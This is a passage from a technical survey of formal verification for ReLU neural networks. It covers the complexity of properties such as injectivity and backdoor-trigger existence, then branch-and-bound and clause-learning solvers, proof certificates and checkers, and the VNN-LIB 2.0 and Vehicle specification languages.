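*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) shows that the hardness does not depend on an elaborate range of inputs. Checking an upper bound on one output of a network with one hidden layer is coNP-hard for every input range that contains a ball, however small. The proof starts from a graph with positive and negative numbers on its edges. An edge between points i and j with number w contributes w·|xᵢ − xⱼ| to the network's output. The output can be positive exactly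 when the points can be split into two groups so that the numbers on the edges between the groups have a positive sum.

Many other requirements are equally hard to verify. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) proved coNP-completeness for robustness around an input and for the equivalence of two networks. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proved it for monotonicity (raising a given input never lowers the output) and for non-interference (the output does not depend on certain secret inputs). These last two properties compare two runs of one network, so a solver can handle them as ordinary queries about a larger network containing two copies of the original.

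### Injectivity and surjectivity

Anyone who wants to recover a network's input from its output needs injectivity, which also compares two runs:

∀x ∀x′ (x ≠ x′ ⇒ N(x) ≠ N(x′)).

Froese and colleagues proved that deciding injectivity is coNP-complete even for a single ReLU layer. They build on a criterion by Michael Puthawala and colleagues: a layer is injective exactly if, in each of its linear regions, the outputs of the active ReLUs determine all the inputs. For example, a layer that outputs only ReLU(x) is not injective, because it sends every negative number to 0, but adding ReLU(−x) as a second output makes it injective, because one of the two is then active whenever x is not 0.

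Checking this criterion region by region takes up to about mᵈ steps for m ReLUs and d inputs. Froese and colleagues found a search that takes about (d + 1)ᵈ steps, times a polynomial factor. With three inputs and 1,000 ReLUs, (d + 1)ᵈ is 64, while mᵈ is a billion. The search looks for a region that violates the criterion and, at each step, picks another ReLU that might be active there. A theorem of geometry guarantees that d + 1 candidates are always enough, and the search goes at most d levels deep.

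Froese and colleagues left open whether injectivity is still in coNP for networks with several layers. Bollig's translation shows that it is, because injectivity at any depth is the negation of a formula whose only quantifiers are "there exists". Injectivity is already coNP-hard for one layer, so it is coNP-complete in general.

The quantifier alternation in surjectivity, ∀y ∃x N(x) = y, causes no difficulty for networks with a single output. For example, the small controller outputs 0 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 0.5, and because it is continuous, it also outputs every value in between.

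Froese and colleagues use a similar shortcut for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They first remove the biases, which shift the output by at most a fixed amount and so cannot affect whether the network is surjective, meaning that its outputs cover the whole number line. Without biases, multiplying the input by any positive factor multiplies the output by the same factor. If some input produces a positive output, its positive multiples therefore produce all positive numbers, and the same holds for negative outputs. The original network is therefore surjective exactly when the network without biases produces both a positive and a negative output.

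This argument yields a Skolem function. For a positive target y, the input (y / N(v))·v works, and negative targets use the same formula with a second v for which N(v) is negative. These two inputs are therefore a complete certificate, and the problem is NP-complete.

This reasoning fails with two outputs because the output can move from one point of the plane to another by going around the points in between. A network whose outputs reach far in every direction may therefore still miss some points. Froese and colleagues suspect that surjectivity is then among the hardest problems with one quantifier alternation.

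### A safe action for every state

The polynomial hierarchy classifies problems by how often their quantifiers alternate. NP and coNP form its first level. The second level contains Π₂ᵖ, the problems of the form "for every short x there is a short y that passes a quick check", and Σ₂ᵖ, where "there is" comes before "for every". Each further alternation adds a level. Most complexity theorists believe that every level contains problems that are not in the levels below it, but nobody has proved this.

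In 1985, Eduardo Sontag showed that deciding LRA sentences with k blocks of like quantifiers is complete for level k of this hierarchy, meaning that the problem belongs to that level and is as hard as any problem in it. The result is not obvious, because the variables range over infinitely many real numbers, while the hierarchy is defined in terms of short strings of digits.

Wurm applied Sontag's theorem to ReLU networks. A network's inputs determine every value inside it, so adding a network to a formula adds no quantifier alternation. The safe-action specification, which requires a safe command u for every state x, is therefore in Π₂ᵖ, and so is surjectivity with any number of outputs.

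This is only an upper bound on the complexity, which can be lower, as it is for surjectivity with one output. Wurm's theorem on backdoors suggests that the bound cannot be lowered for safe actions in general. A backdoor trigger is a small patch of fixed values that makes an image classifier choose a certain class whatever the rest of the image contains. TheSTATEMENT "there is a trigger" therefore has the form ∃∀. Deciding whether it is true is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the patch may only use values from a finite list.

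The negation is that for every patch, some choice of the remaining inputs keeps the network out of that class. If we treat the patch as the state and the remaining inputs as the action, this means that every state has a safe action. Checking this is therefore Π₂ᵖ-complete when each state variable takes values from a finite list.

The proof depends on restricting the trigger to a finite list of values. Wurm again uses a network that counts satisfied clauses, but in this version an input of ½ makes both a variable and its negation count as false. The clause (A ∨ ¬A ∨ A) is true whether A is true or false, yet the network outputs 0 for it when the input for A is ½. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is just as hard when the trigger can take any real value.

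If a program could settle every such specification with a polynomial number of calls to an ordinary network verifier, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse: all its higher levels would coincide with a class near the second. Most experts believe that it does not collapse. If they are right, procedures that alternate between proposing a state and looking for a command, such as that of Reynolds and colleagues, must sometimes need a very large number of rounds.

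### Many alternations, or one fixed question

Some natural requirements have more quantifier alternations. For example, describing the slope of a network's output requires the definition of a limit, which has the form "for all ε there is a δ such that for all x". Sontag's theorem covers this case and every other fixed number of quantifier blocks.

If formulas may contain any number of quantifier alternations, no level of the polynomial hierarchy contains the problem of deciding them, unless the hierarchy collapses. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that every decision procedure for LRA takes at least exponential time on some formulas. Known procedures take at most doubly exponential time.

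All these results let the formula grow with the network, but an engineer may want to ask the same short question about larger and larger networks. *Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2024) studies this case by treating a network as a database of weights and biases. For ReLU networks with a fixed number of hidden layers, it shows how to translate any LRA question about the network's function into a query in a database language similar to SQL. The query runs in time polynomial in the size of the network, even if the question contains alternations.

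This is consistent with NP-hardness because a fixed question has a fixed number of inputs, while the networks that encode 3-SAT need another input for each variable. The polynomial may also have a very high degree. Grohe and colleagues describe the algorithms for evaluating logical questions over the reals as notoriously complex, and they use this logic mainly as a standard for judging what a query language can express.

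### Polynomial constraints

LRA cannot multiply two variables, so it cannot express that an input lies within an ordinary circle around a point:

(x₁ − a₁)² + (x₂ − a₂)² ≤ r².

Alfred Tarski proved that the arithmetic of the real numbers remains decidable when one adds multiplication. He too eliminated quantifiers. A familiar example from school is

∃x (x² + bx + c = 0), which is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0.

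The condition on the right does not contain x. Tarski showed how to find such a condition for any combination of polynomial equations and inequalities. A ReLU network translates into LRA, which is part of this language, so specifications with polynomial constraints are also decidable, whatever their pattern of quantifiers.

Multiplication can make counterexamples harder to write down, though, because a satisfiable formula may have no rational model. For example, x·x = 2 has only irrational solutions. A solver has to describe these indirectly, for instance by defining √2 as the positive root of x² − 2.

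If some variables have no quantifier, elimination gives a description of all the values that make the formula true. For the small controller, it turns

∃x (−1 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1 ∧ N(x) = y)

into 0 ≤ y ∧ y ≤ 0.5, which is the exact range of possible commands. Grohe and colleagues use this to explain decisions. Suppose a bank's network F rejects an applicant with data a, and it would have needed a score above 0.9 to approve the loan. The formula

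F(x) > 0.9 ∧ ∀y (F(y) > 0.9 ⇒ distance(x, a) ≤ distance(y, a))

describes the smallest changes that would have led to approval.

The running time of Tarski's procedure exceeds every fixed tower of exponentials, but later algorithms need only doubly exponential time. For formulas whose only quantifiers are "there exists", the problem is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The problems that translate into this one form a class called ∃ℝ, which contains NP and is probably larger.

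Multiplication can make a specification harder to check, depending on where it occurs. Wurm considers how far apart two inputs can be if both lead to outputs in a given region. This indicates how much one can infer about the input from the output. Checking that this distance stays within a given limit is coNP-complete, even for Euclidean distance, which involves squaring. If we fix which ReLUs are active in each run, the possible pairs of inputs form a polyhedron. If the distance has a maximum, some vertex of this polyhedron attains it, and vertices have short descriptions.

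A memory fault or an imprecise analog chip can change a network's weights, so an engineer may want to know whether the controller stays safe when each weight is slightly off. The uncertain weights are then variables too, and each layer multiplies its weights by the values it receives. Over several layers, these products become polynomials of high degree.

Wurm proved that deciding whether some combination of weight errors and inputs causes a violation is ∃ℝ-complete. This holds even for networks without activation functions, for which the same question with exact weights can be answered in polynomial time. The result still holds if the permitted errors shrink as the network grows, so better hardware does not remove the difficulty. However, the proof relies on some stored weights appearing in two places in the network, as in the convolutional layers of image classifiers.

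Multiplication can also enter through the activation function. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks that compute polynomials, and measures robustness as the distance from an input to the nearest point where the classification changes. It estimates how hard this distance is to compute by counting the candidates that algebra yields for the nearest point. Tarski's theorem covers these networks too, but not those with sigmoid or tanh, which involve the exponential function.

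### Decidability and cost by type of specification

The table shows the quantifiers of the specification, so the query has the opposite ones. The networks are ReLU networks with exact weights unless a row lists another kind.

| Specification | Quantifiers | Decidable? | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output bound, network without activation functions | ∀ | yes | polynomial time |
| Output bound, robustness, equivalence, monotonicity | ∀ | yes | coNP-complete |
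| Injectivity | ∀ | yes | coNP-complete |
| Surjectivity, one hidden layer and one output | ∀∃ | yes | NP-complete |
| Surjectivity, several outputs | ∀∃ | yes | in Π₂ᵖ, perhaps complete |
| Safe action for every state | ∀∃ | yes | in Π₂ᵖ, and complete if state variables take values from a finite list |
| Existence of a backdoor trigger with values from a finite list | ∃∀ | yes | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Any LRA specification with k blocks of quantifiers | k alternating blocks | yes | complete for level k of the polynomial hierarchy |
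| Any LRA specification | any | yes | between exponential and doubly exponential time |
| Safety under small errors in the weights | ∀ | yes | negation is ∃ℝ-complete |
| Any specification with polynomial constraints | any | yes | at most doubly exponential time |
| Output bound, network that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic activation | ∀ | unknown | unknown |

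## How does a solver reach a model or a proof of unsatisfiability?

An aircraft network with 300 ReLUs has too many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs to solve a linear program for each one. Complete solvers therefore start by approximating all the ReLUs at once, and they consider active and inactive cases separately only where the approximation is too coarse to give an answer.

### Replacing a ReLU with a triangle

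Take the small controller N(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) with the limit 0.6, and write a and b for the outputs of its two ReLUs. The query is

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1, a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x − 0.5), y = a − 2b, y > 0.6.

Everything in it is linear except the two ReLU equations. A solver first bounds the input to each ReLU. Here x lies between −1 and 1, and x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5. A ReLU is linear over any range that lies entirely on one side of zero. Both of these ranges contain zero, so both ReLUs are undecided.

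The solver replaces the equation of an undecided ReLU with linear inequalities that every point on the ReLU's graph satisfies. For a, these are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ (x + 1)/2.

The first two hold for any ReLU. The third comes from the straight line between the ends of the graph, (−1, 0) and (1, 1). Together they describe a triangle that contains the graph. The inequalities for b are b ≥ 0, b ≥ x − 0.5 and b ≤ (x + 1)/4.

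The result is a linear relaxation of the query, which a linear programming solver can decide quickly. The relaxation allows every combination of values that the network can produce, plus some that it can't. If the relaxation has no solution, the query has no model. But a solution to the relaxation may not be a model of the query. Here the relaxation has the solution x = 0.5, a = 0.75, b = 0, y = 0.75, but the controller outputs 0.5 at that input, so this solution doesn't settle whether the query has a model.

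A relaxation can still be enough to prove an easier requirement. The largest y it allows here is 0.75, so a solver could prove a limit of 0.8 without splitting into cases. Interval reasoning alone could not prove that limit, because it gave an upper bound of 1. Large networks have many neurons to bound, and according to *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), most verifiers avoid solving a linear program for each one. Instead, they propagate bounds that take less computation through the network layer by layer.

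### Splitting a ReLU into its two cases

The false solution has a = 0.75 although ReLU(0.5) is 0.5. The solver can rule out such errors by splitting the first ReLU into its two linear cases.

If x ≥ 0, then a = x, and the command is y = x − 2b. The relaxation of the second ReLU still says b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x − 0.5. Adding these gives 2b ≥ x − 0.5, so

y = x − 2b ≤ 0.5.

This contradicts y > 0.6. If x ≤ 0, then a = 0 and y = −2b ≤ 0, which is also a contradiction. Both cases lead to contradictions, so the query is unsatisfiable. The solver needed only two cases because the relaxation of the second ReLU was tight enough to produce a contradiction in each.

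Now change the query to y ≥ 0.4. The case x ≥ 0 has solutions this time, and the linear solver might return x = 0.45, b = 0, y = 0.45. These values satisfy the exact equation b = ReLU(x − 0.5), because x − 0.5 is negative. The solver has found a model and can stop without looking at the other case. (Any x between 0.4 and 0.6 would do. Which one comes back depends on the linear solver.)

The general procedure is:

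1. Bound the input of every ReLU, and treat those that cannot change sign as linear.
2. Relax the undecided ReLUs and solve the resulting linear program.
3. If it has no solution, close this case.
4. If its solution satisfies all the exact ReLU equations, return it as a model.
5. Otherwise, split one undecided ReLU and repeat the procedure for both cases.

If every case closes, the answer is "unsatisfiable". This kind of search is called branch and bound. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) showed that several earlier verifiers were special cases of it. Branch-and-bound verifiers differ mainly in how they compute bounds and choose the next ReLU to split.

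### Why the search ends

Each split fixes the case of one ReLU for the rest of that branch, so with n ReLUs no path through the search can contain more than n splits. Once every ReLU is fixed, nothing is left to relax, so the linear program is exact and its answer is final. There are at most 2ⁿ complete choices of cases, so the search tree has fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ nodes.

The linear solver must also terminate. The usual one, the simplex algorithm, moves from one candidate solution to another by exchanging variables, and it can cycle forever if it chooses them badly. Certain rules for choosing the variables prevent this.

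Splitting ReLUs, and not just the range of inputs, matters for termination. Suppose a program repeatedly halves the range [−1, 1] and uses interval reasoning on each piece. The query y > 0.5 has no model, but the program can never rule one out on the piece just to the right of 0.5. On [0.5, 0.5 + δ], the first ReLU can be as large as 0.5 + δ and the second as small as 0, so the bound on y is 0.5 + δ. This is above 0.5 for every δ > 0, so the program would keep cutting forever. Splitting the first ReLU is enough to settle the query, since the case x ≥ 0 gives y ≤ 0.5.

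Input splitting can be useful when a network has few inputs, and it can be complete with better bounds. For networks with many inputs, *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes ReLU splitting as far more efficient.

### Repairing candidates in Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) introduced a solver that extends the simplex algorithm. Simplex keeps a value for every variable. These values always satisfy the linear equations, but some may temporarily lie outside their bounds, and the algorithm repairs them step by step. Reluplex also lets a ReLU's output temporarily differ from the correct value for its input, and repairs that too.

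For the query y ≥ 0.4, such a search could begin with every variable at 0. Since y is too small, the search raises a to 0.4, which makes y = 0.4. Now a no longer equals ReLU(x), so the search raises x to 0.4. The second ReLU receives −0.1 and correctly outputs 0. All constraints now hold, so the search has found a model without splitting any ReLU into cases.

With y ≥ 0.6, the same repairs don't produce a solution. The search raises a and x to 0.6, but the second ReLU must then output 0.1, which brings y down to 0.4. Raising a and x to 0.8 makes the second ReLU output 0.3, and y falls to 0.2. Each repair breaks another constraint, and the search may continue this way indefinitely, because the linear part of the query has solutions and simplex alone will never find a contradiction.

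Reluplex therefore splits a ReLU when repairs do not settle it. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that some splits may be necessary to guarantee termination, but that many queries need few. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks and could verify networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could.

### Learning from a contradiction

Plain branch and bound can derive the same contradiction many times. For instance, if two ReLUs can never both be active, the solver may have to derive this separately for each setting of the ReLUs it split before them. Solvers for logical formulas have long avoided this repetition by recording the reason for each contradiction.

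Solvers use a method called DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed it in the early 1960s for formulas made of true-or-false variables. It guesses the value of a variable, works out what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. DPLL(T) adds a second program that checks whether the guesses are consistent with a theory T, such as linear real arithmetic (LRA).

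*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) presents a solver of this kind called NeuralSAT. Each ReLU has a true-or-false variable that is true when the ReLU is active. The arithmetic part uses linear programming and a relaxation of the undecided ReLUs.

For the small controller, let p mean that the first ReLU is active. A run on the query y > 0.6 could go as follows:

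- Without any guesses, the relaxation allows y = 0.75, so the solver has to guess.
- It guesses that p is false. The arithmetic part finds y ≤ 0, which is a contradiction.
- It records the clause "p" and takes back the guess. Now p must be true, and no guess is involved.
- The arithmetic part finds y ≤ 0.5. This contradiction does not depend on any guess, so the query is unsatisfiable.

In larger networks, a learned clause usually involves several ReLUs, such as "the third is inactive or the eighth is active". If the third is active, the solver can deduce without further arithmetic that the eighth is active too. It can also infer a ReLU's state from bounds on its input. In the small controller, x ≤ 0 forces x − 0.5 below zero, so assuming that the first ReLU is inactive makes the second inactive too.

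A clause about c of a network's n ReLUs excludes 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ complete combinations. On the largest network that Duong and colleagues tested, which had 62,464 ReLUs, the solver learned clauses of 16 ReLUs on average. A clause of that length excludes 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ combinations, but this is only one in every 65,536, so a solver still needs many clauses or good bounds.

NeuralSAT also restarts its search from time to time, dropping its guesses but keeping the clauses it has learned, so that it doesn't get stuck after a poor early choice. On 60 deliberately hard queries about image classifiers, Duong and colleagues verified 58 with restarts and 38 without. Both versions learned clauses, so the difference measures only the benefit of adding restarts to clause learning. The competing verifier α-β-CROWN, which learned no clauses, verified all 60. Its developers had optimized it for years and tuned it for individual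 benchmarks.

### Why learned clauses do not prevent termination

A solver that jumps back and forth between guesses still makes progress, though this is not obvious. We can track its progress with a number whose digits after the point are counts of settled ReLUs. The first digit counts the ReLUs settled without a guess, the second counts those settled since the first guess (including the guess itself), the third counts those settled since the second guess, and so on. The number is written in a base large enough for each count to be a single digit.

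In the run above, the number starts at 0. The wrong guess makes it 0.01, because no ReLU was settled before the guess and one was settled after it. The learned clause then settles the first ReLU without a guess, so the number becomes 0.1. Going back erases digits on the right but raises a digit further to the left. A new guess adds a digit on the right, and every inference raises the last digit. The number therefore only goes up. With n ReLUs, there are at most n guesses and each digit is at most n, so the number can take only finitely many values.

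The clauses cannot make the solver run forever, because only finitely many different clauses about n ReLUs exist. They also cannot exclude a model, because each one follows logically from the query. When every ReLU has a state that the arithmetic part accepts, the linear program is exact and its solution is a model.

Duong and colleagues give a similar proof for their algorithm without restarts, and cite earlier work that extends the argument to cover restarts. A program that kept restarting before learning anything new could run forever. In their experiments, Duong and colleagues allowed at most three restarts per query, which rules this out.

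Before the full search, NeuralSAT runs two attack algorithms to look for an input that violates the requirement. One uses random sampling and the other uses gradients. They aren't guaranteed to find such an input, but any they find is as valid a counterexample as one from the full search.

### Reusing clauses in later queries

Engineers often ask a series of similar questions about one network. For example, they may test one range after another to find the largest range around an input in which a classifier's decision stays the same. Verifiers normally start over for each question.

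*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) keeps the learned clauses from one query to the next. This is correct when the new query's permitted inputs and unwanted outputs are both subsets of the old query's, because any combination of ReLU states that was impossible in the old query is then also impossible in the new one.

The condition is necessary. The solver learned from y > 0.6 that the first ReLU of the small controller must be active. Suppose the next query is whether some x between −1 and −0.5 gives y ≥ −0.1. Every such x does, since the controller outputs 0 there. But the first ReLU is inactive on that range, so a solver that kept the learned clause would wrongly answer "unsatisfiable".

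Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou, the successor of Reluplex. They tested it on three tasks: finding the largest robust range, verifying a requirement by splitting the inputs, and finding a minimal set of input features that is enough to determine a decision. The method made Marabou up to 1.9 times as fast. This is a useful gain and required very little change to the solver, but the worst case is still exponential.

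### Farkas' lemma

Solvers are complicated programs that may contain bugs or make rounding errors. A user can easily confirm a model, but needs a reason for each case the solver ruled out to check an answer of "unsatisfiable".

Farkas' lemma provides a proof of unsatisfiability for every closed case, since each is a contradictory set of linear constraints. By this lemma, a system of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when we can multiply each inequality by a nonnegative number and add the results to get an obviously false statement, such as 0 ≥ 1. If the system also contains equations, their multipliers may be negative.

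The multipliers are a certificate of unsatisfiability. For the case x ≥ 0 of the query y > 0.6, they are all 1:

| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| b ≥ 0 | 1 |
| b − x + 0.5 ≥ 0 | 1 |
| y − 0.6 > 0 | 1 |
| x − 2b − y = 0 | 1 |

In the sum, x, b and y cancel, leaving −0.1 > 0. This is another form of the earlier argument, in which adding the two lower bounds on b gave 2b ≥ x − 0.5, and hence y ≤ 0.5. In the case x ≤ 0, the equation for the command is −2b − y = 0. Adding this equation to y − 0.6 > 0 and twice b ≥ 0 gives −0.6 > 0.

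Checking such a certificate takes only multiplication and addition. Finding one is harder, but a simplex solver has already computed most of what is needed. The algorithm changes its equations only by adding multiples of them to each other. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) made Marabou record how each current equation arises from the original ones. When an equation contradicts the bounds of its variables, this record gives the certificate's multipliers.

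Their version of the lemma stores one multiplier per equation. It needs no separate multipliers for the bounds, because these follow from the weighted sum of the equations. A variable with a positive coefficient in that sum contributes at most the coefficient times its upper bound, and one with a negative coefficient contributes at most the coefficient times its lower bound. If these maximum contributions add up to less than zero, the equations cannot all hold within the bounds.

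Solvers also tighten bounds thousands of times during a run. Storing a separate proof for each step would use too much memory, so Isac and colleagues keep two lists of multipliers for each variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Both lists refer back to the constraints of the case, however many intermediate steps there were.

Some bounds follow from the shape of the ReLU rather than from adding linear constraints. For example, if x ≤ 0 then x − 0.5 is negative, so b = 0. The proof records such a step as a lemma, with the rule that justifies it and the multipliers for the bound it started from.

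### Proof trees and the programs that check them

A complete proof is a tree with the same shape as the search. Each inner node contains a split, and each leaf contains the multipliers that close a case. The proof for the small controller has one inner node, which splits on the first ReLU, and the two leaves described above.

A separate checker walks through the tree. It confirms that

- the root contains the original query,
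- the branches at every split cover both cases of a ReLU,
- each lemma follows from one of the permitted rules, and
- the multipliers at every leaf produce a contradiction.

The checker does not depend on how the solver chose its splits or found its bounds, so it can be a much smaller program. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that verifying the checker is a realistic substitute for verifying the solver.

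In 2022, Isac and colleagues tried this on 45 of the aircraft networks, with four requirements for each. Marabou found 113 of the 180 queries unsatisfiable, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 of these leaves, spread over 16 queries. An independent solver, cvc5, showed in under 20 seconds per case that all 77 were contradictory, so Marabou's answers were right even though some of its multipliers were wrong.

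Recording the proofs made Marabou 5.7% slower on average, and checking them took less time than the original search. The full overhead may be higher, because the experiments switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet justify their bounds. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) lists memory use and the loss of such optimizations as the two main drawbacks of producing proofs.

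The first checker used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote it in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. Their version computes with exact numbers. They also proved in Imandra that the checker's central step is correct, meaning that valid multipliers imply the constraints are unsatisfiable. They proved some properties of the rest of the program, including parts of the tree traversal, but not that the whole program is correct.

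Making the checker this reliable made it slower. It also lacks support for some basic optimizations that solvers use, which limits it to proofs about small networks.

### How large the proofs become

A model for one of the aircraft networks consists of five input values, while a proof that no model exists may need a leaf for every combination of ReLU states. If some proof format kept every such proof short, NP would equal coNP.

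Actual proofs are far smaller than the worst case but still large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 302,000 lists of multipliers per proof for the aircraft networks, counting both leaves and lemmas. Marabou ran out of its 16 GB of memory on 57 of 180 queries.

Most of these lists turned out to be unnecessary because solvers record lemmas as soon as they find them, before it is clear whether a contradiction will depend on them. For example, in the case x ≤ 0 of the small controller, the solver can record the lemma b = 0, but the contradiction uses only b ≥ 0, so the proof is complete without the lemma.

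Isac and colleagues trace each contradiction back to the lemmas it uses and delete the rest. This alone shrank the proofs for the aircraft networks by 80%. They then look for lemmas that a contradiction uses but does not need. If the multipliers produce −2 > 0, for example, they can replace some tightened bounds with the looser original ones, as long as the left-hand side stays below zero. This second step brought the total reduction to about 82%.

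The preferred method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller across six sets of benchmarks and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer on most of the sets. On the aircraft networks, deleting unused lemmas let Marabou prove 107 queries unsatisfiable instead of 82, with no memory failures. Adding the preferred second step made the proofs smaller still, but Marabou then proved only 96 queries unsatisfiable and had 20 memory failures.

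### Using proofs to guide the search

The multipliers also show which guesses led to a contradiction. Suppose a solver guesses that the second ReLU of the small controller is inactive, then that the first is inactive too, and reaches a contradiction. The certificate uses a = 0, b ≥ 0 and y > 0.6, none of which depends on the guess about the second ReLU. The solver can therefore learn that the first ReLU is active. This clause is stronger than the one it would learn from using both guesses, which is that at least one of the two ReLUs is active. With the stronger clause, the solver doesn't have to repeat the argument for the case where the second ReLU is active.

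*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a solver built on this idea. The solver combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a solver for formulas with true-or-false variables. It writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for solvers that combine logic with arithmetic, and an existing checker, Carcara, can read them. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it computes with exact numbers and is much smaller than the solver.

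On average, PICID solved unsatisfiable queries 2.3 to 5 times as fast as a version of Marabou that produced the same kind of proof. On satisfiable queries, it ranged from slower to almost three times as fast. This is expected because a solver can stop at the first model it finds and may have little use for a record of past contradictions.

Detailed proofs still restrict which shortcuts a solver can take. NeuralSAT answered all 180 aircraft queries, while PICID answered 155 using 16 processor cores. NeuralSAT can also produce proofs, but they leave out more steps, which its checker must fill in by repeatedly calling another optimization program. Proofs passed the check for 58 of NeuralSAT's 135 "unsatisfiable" answers and 98 of PICID's 110.

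Across all four sets of benchmarks, more than 99% of the PICID proofs whose checks finished within the limits passed. The failures were concentrated in CERSYVE, a small set of networks that serve as safety certificates for control systems. With 16 cores, PICID reported ten CERSYVE queries unsatisfiable, but only six of the ten proofs were fully valid. Carcara rejected two, and the other two contained steps that PICID had marked as gaps because it could not justify them.

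In one CERSYVE query, PICID returned "unsatisfiable" although a counterexample existed. The proof for this query also had gaps, which showed where in the search the error could have occurred. A user who relied on the answer alone would have believed the network was safe.

Marabou simplifies each query before it starts recording a proof, and PICID inherits this behavior. Even when the proof has no gaps, Carcara therefore checks only that the simplified query is unsatisfiable, and the user has to trust that the simplification was correct.

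## How do specification languages stay within what solvers can decide?

A solver accepts conditions on the numbers that enter and leave a network. Engineers write requirements about other things, such as distances in feet, pairs of similar loan applicants or stop signs. A specification language lets them write requirements in terms closer to these, and its compiler translates the requirements into queries. The compiler keeps the check decidable by rejecting every formula it cannot turn into finitely many queries that solvers accept. This rule is stricter than decidability requires, so the compiler also rejects formulas that a known procedure could decide.

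### The embedding gap

The aircraft requirement about a distant intruder applies when the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away. The network's designers normalise its inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by a range, so the network and the solvers receive normalised values instead of feet. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* uses the term "embedding gap" for this difference between the quantities people reason about and the numbers a network processes.

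The gap can distort a requirement, for example when an input is yes-or-no. If 0 means no and 1 means yes, the exact condition is x = 0 ∨ x = 1, but each such disjunction makes the query much harder to solve, so users usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead. A solver may then return a counterexample such as x = 0.97, which corresponds to nothing in the real world.

The queries are also hard for people to read. In version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the format that most solvers share, a one-line robustness formula expanded to a couple of thousand lines for a small image, because every pixel needed its own bounds. That version could describe only one network with one input and one output. It had no formally defined syntax, and solvers ended up with incompatible variants.

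### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Version 2.0, which Roy and colleagues published in May 2026, has a fixed grammar. A query begins with a version number, then declares its networks, then lists assertions. For the small controller N(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) and the limit 0.6, the declarations and assertions are:

```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
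(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.6))
```

The type `real` explicitly allows the solver to treat the network as a function on the real numbers, even though the deployed network rounds. A user who wants an answer about the rounded computation writes a type such as `float32` instead.

Defining precisely what such a query means was difficult because the network is in a separate file, usually in the ONNX format, which has no formal semantics. The ONNX documentation explains the convolution operator, for example, in a single sentence. Roy and colleagues solve this with a "network theory", a list of what any file format must supply, including its number types, its arithmetic and comparisons, and the mathematical function that each network computes. Given these, a query has a definite truth value for any choice of networks. A new release of ONNX then needs a new network theory but not a new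 version of VNN-LIB.

They also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a programming language with computer-checked proofs. This rules out contradictions between the syntax, the typing rules and the semantics. It also gives anyone who tries to prove a solver correct an exact statement to work from, though it does not include such a proof.

A query can now declare several networks. The keyword `equal-to` marks a second declaration as referring to the same network as the first, so a solver can reuse bounds it has already derived. The keyword `isomorphic-to` marks a network with the same structure but different weights, such as a retrained version. Assertions can also refer to values inside a network.

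The format alone does not guarantee decidability, because it permits any activation function that the network file can contain, including those for which no decision procedure is known. It also permits multiplication of variables, but verification of ReLU networks over the reals remains decidable because Tarski's theorem covers polynomial constraints. A solver need not support the whole format, and a standard command-line interface lets other programs find out which features it supports.

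### How Vehicle eliminates the user's variables

Vehicle, a specification language with its own compiler, lets users write formulas in their own variables. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, explain the compiler with a network f that has two inputs:

∃a₀ ∃a₁ (a₀ > 0 ∧ a₁ > 0 ∧ f(a₀ + a₁, a₀ − a₁) > 0).

A general solver for arithmetic could take a₀ and a₁ as extra variables, but VNN-LIB doesn't allow them because most network verifiers propagate bounds from a network's inputs to its outputs. The compiler therefore has to restate the conditions in terms of the network's inputs, x₀ and x₁, and its output, y.

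It first replaces the application of f with y and records what the inputs are:

x₀ = a₀ + a₁, x₁ = a₀ − a₁.

Next it solves these equations for the user's variables:

a₀ = (x₀ + x₁)/2, a₁ = (x₀ − x₁)/2.

Finally it substitutes the solutions into the remaining conditions, which become

x₀ + x₁ > 0 ∧ x₀ − x₁ > 0 ∧ y > 0.

This is the easiest case of quantifier elimination. An equation for a variable leaves only one test point to try, so substituting that point loses no solutions. Solutions can also be translated back into the user's variables. For example, if a solver finds the input (3, 1), then a₀ = 2 and a₁ = 1.

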